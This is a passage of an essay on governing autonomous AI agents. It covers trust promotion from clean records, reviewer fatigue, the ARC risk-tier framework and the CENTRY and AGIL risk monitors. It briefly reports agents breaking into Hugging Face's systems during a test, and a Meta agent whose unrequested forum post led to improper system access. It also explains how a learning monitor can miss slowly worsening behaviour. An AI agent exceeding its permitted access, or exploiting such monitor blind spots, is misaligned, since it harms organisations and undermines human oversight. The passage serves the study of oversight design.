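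Security incidents involving agents are now on record. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in 2026. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) describes a case at Meta in March that involved no attacker. An agent posted unrequested advice on an internal forum, which set off a chain of events that gave engineers access to systems they were not supposed to see. Such incidents support Rehberger's claim that agents are unreliable, but they also make it harder to loosen the rules on the ground that nothing has happened.

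Rehberger is right that a clean record is especially weak evidence about attacks. Mechanical faults turn up at a steady rate, but an attacker who finds a method that works can reuse it immediately. A million uneventful actions are therefore little guide to what will happen once someone finds such a method. His argument applies best to the users and employers who have switched off approval without replacing it. They have no test results of their own, and often their only reason is that it worked last time.

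### What a clean record can earn

Suppose that a company gives an agent more freedom after 100 actions without a serious failure. If the agent fails with probability *p* on each action, and failures are independent, its chance of promotion is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. A rule that demanded 3,000 clean actions would produce very different results:

| True failure rate | Promoted after 100 clean actions | Promoted after 3,000 clean actions |
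|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | Almost never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 74% |

The short rule promotes more than a third of the agents that fail on average once in 100 actions. Each would then cause about ten serious failures in its next 1,000 actions, with less supervision. If the company started with equal numbers of 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 agents, 29 per cent of those it promoted would be 1-in-100 agents. If a failure only restarts the count, a 1-in-100 agent has a 90 per cent chance of being promoted within five attempts.

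Reviewer fatigue makes an agent's record unreliable. If reviewers notice only 13.6 per cent of dangerous actions, as in Anthropic's study, and nobody discovers the rest later, a 1-in-100 agent has an 87 per cent chance of appearing to have a clean record. It would look almost as good as an agent ten times safer.

A sounder rule would need several things that the simple count lacks:

- Enough trials: by the same "rule of three" that applies to shuttle flights, about 3,000 clean actions are needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.
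- Relevant trials: a thousand safe file reads are not evidence about deletions, so only actions like those the agent will be allowed to take should count.
- Reliable detection: the company should plant known failures to find out how many its reviewers catch.
- A fresh start: a new model, new tools or a new kind of task should reset the record, because the old trials describe a different agent.
- A way back down: the company should decide in advance which failures will cost the agent its freedom, and limit how often it can try again.

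No practical number of trials is enough to justify letting an agent take irreversible actions with very severe effects without human approval. A person should keep approving these actions, and should get few enough requests to read each one.

Claude Code and Codex mostly use an agent's record to tighten control over it. After the agent's actions have been refused repeatedly, they return decisions to the user or stop work. Users loosen the settings themselves after a run of good sessions, without keeping a count of how the agent has performed.

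### ARC: one high score sets the tier

Researchers have proposed more systematic ways to decide how much freedom an agent should have. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score a whole agent before an organisation starts using it. They rate it from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions:

| Dimension | Scores 1 if the agent | Scores 3 if the agent |
|---|---|---|
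| Autonomy | Needs a person for every action | Has no real-time oversight |
| Decision scope | Makes decisions about one task | Makes decisions for the whole organisation |
| Temporal coupling | Takes isolated actions | Runs in a continuous feedback loop |
| Action authority | Only reads or advises | Can carry out full transactions |
| System reach | Uses one internal system | Uses outside systems |
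| Blast radius | Could harm one user or a small group | Could harm the whole organisation or the public |
| Persistence | Has no memory | Has long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Does only what people can fully undo | Does things that are irreversible or cascade |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents |
| Data sensitivity | Handles public data | Handles regulated or highly valuable data |
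| Aggregation risk | Does not combine data | Combines data across sessions or draws inferences from it |
| Data egress paths | Has tightly limited outputs | Can send data out by several tools or outside routes |

A single score of 3 puts an agent in the top tier, however low its other scores are. Full autonomy also puts it there, as measured on a separate five-level scale from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. The essay treats autonomy as a choice developers make, not an automatic result of greater ability. Top-tier agents need controls such as outside validation and continuous monitoring, and sometimes board approval.

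This rule prevents the offsetting that Canada's questionnaire allows when it adds up points. In one of ARC's examples, a program that advises on decisions averages only 1.42 but is in the top tier because it handles regulated data. ARC also calculates an average to separate the lower tiers, but this average can never change the result, because any agent that averages 1.5 or more must have scored at least one 2, which already puts it in the middle tier.

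The drawback is that the top tier fills up quickly. If an agent had an independent one-in-ten chance of scoring 3 on each dimension, it would have a 72 per cent chance of being placed in the top tier. Four of the seven example agents are in that tier and none is in the lowest. Staff at an organisation that must treat most of its agents as high-risk may develop the same fatigue as users who face too many approval requests.

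A group of agents takes the tier of its highest member, so a group with one top-tier agent and three harmless ones is placed in the top tier. This is sensible because a dangerous agent can act through the others, but it misses danger that comes only from the combination. For example, an agent that reads confidential files and another that sends out reports might each be in the middle tier, yet together they could leak the files. Liu and colleagues plan to cover groups of agents more fully in later work.

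They tested ARC only on invented profiles of typical agents, not on real systems, and acknowledge that different people may score the same agent differently. One of their own scores shows how easily this can happen. They give their example of an agent that makes purchases and payments a 1 for action authority, although the scoring table reserves 3 for agents that can carry out full transactions. A 3 would move the agent from the middle tier to the top. They also describe ARC as a static snapshot and tell users to repeat the assessment when an agent's abilities, tools or setting change.

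### CENTRY: a risk estimate that changes as the system runs

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitor that revises its estimate of risk after every interaction. It watches what a system receives and does, without access to its internal workings, and repeats four steps:

1. Surprise: it compares the latest interaction with its forecast. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to what happened, so an event it thought 50 per cent likely scores 0.7 and one it thought 0.1 per cent likely scores 6.9.
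2. Explain: it updates its estimates of the risk that comes from the system's data, hardware and model, and turns each into a rating from 0 to 1.
3. Learn: it adjusts its forecasting model and its policy for intervening.
4. Predict: it forecasts the next interaction.

Each estimate has a mean and a variance, which measures how uncertain it is. In the simplest case, the monitor combines the old estimate with a new reading and gives more weight to whichever is more certain:

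new estimate = (old estimate ÷ old variance + reading ÷ reading variance) ÷ (1 ÷ old variance + 1 ÷ reading variance)

Suppose that the risk from a model starts at 0.2 with a variance of 0.01, and that its behaviour then produces three readings of 0.6, each with a variance of 0.03. The company has set a "risk budget", or maximum acceptable risk, of 0.5:

| Readings so far | Estimated risk | Variance | Chance that the risk is above 0.5 |
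|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.0100 | 0.1% |
| One | 0.30 | 0.0075 | 1.0% |
| Two | 0.36 | 0.0060 | 3.5% |
| Three | 0.40 | 0.0050 | 7.9% |

If the company accepts at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the budget, the monitor intervenes after the third reading. It could restrict the system's data or computing power, replace the model or require more safeguards. The monitor responds to a pattern of odd results, not a single one. The full version also accounts for drift in the risk between readings and looks several steps ahead.

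Banerjee and Raju prove that such a monitor can keep risk within its budget if its probabilities are accurate and a suitable intervention is available. Those are large assumptions for a new kind of agent. Training the monitor to distinguish sources of risk would require well-documented cases of bad behaviour with known causes, and people would still have to decide how much harm a rating of 0.5 represents. The paper includes proofs and an illustrative example but reports no results from a live system.

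Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi apply continuous scoring to single interactions. Their design, called AGIL, would permit each interaction, modify it (for example by removing personal data), deny it or refer it to a person, ideally within a tenth of a second. They argue that a tier fixed when a system goes into use cannot reflect later changes in the system's behaviour. They compared the design with three past incidents but have not built or tested it.

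A monitor that keeps learning could repeat NASA's mistake automatically. If an agent's behaviour gets worse slowly, each action resembles the ones just before it, so the monitor's forecast shifts to match and surprise stays low. Banerjee and Raju partly guard against this by not treating surprise as a measure of risk and by asking for independent evidence before the monitor learns from its own explanations. The budget is the only standard in their scheme that does not change with the agent's behaviour, so the protection depends on who may raise it and what evidence they need.
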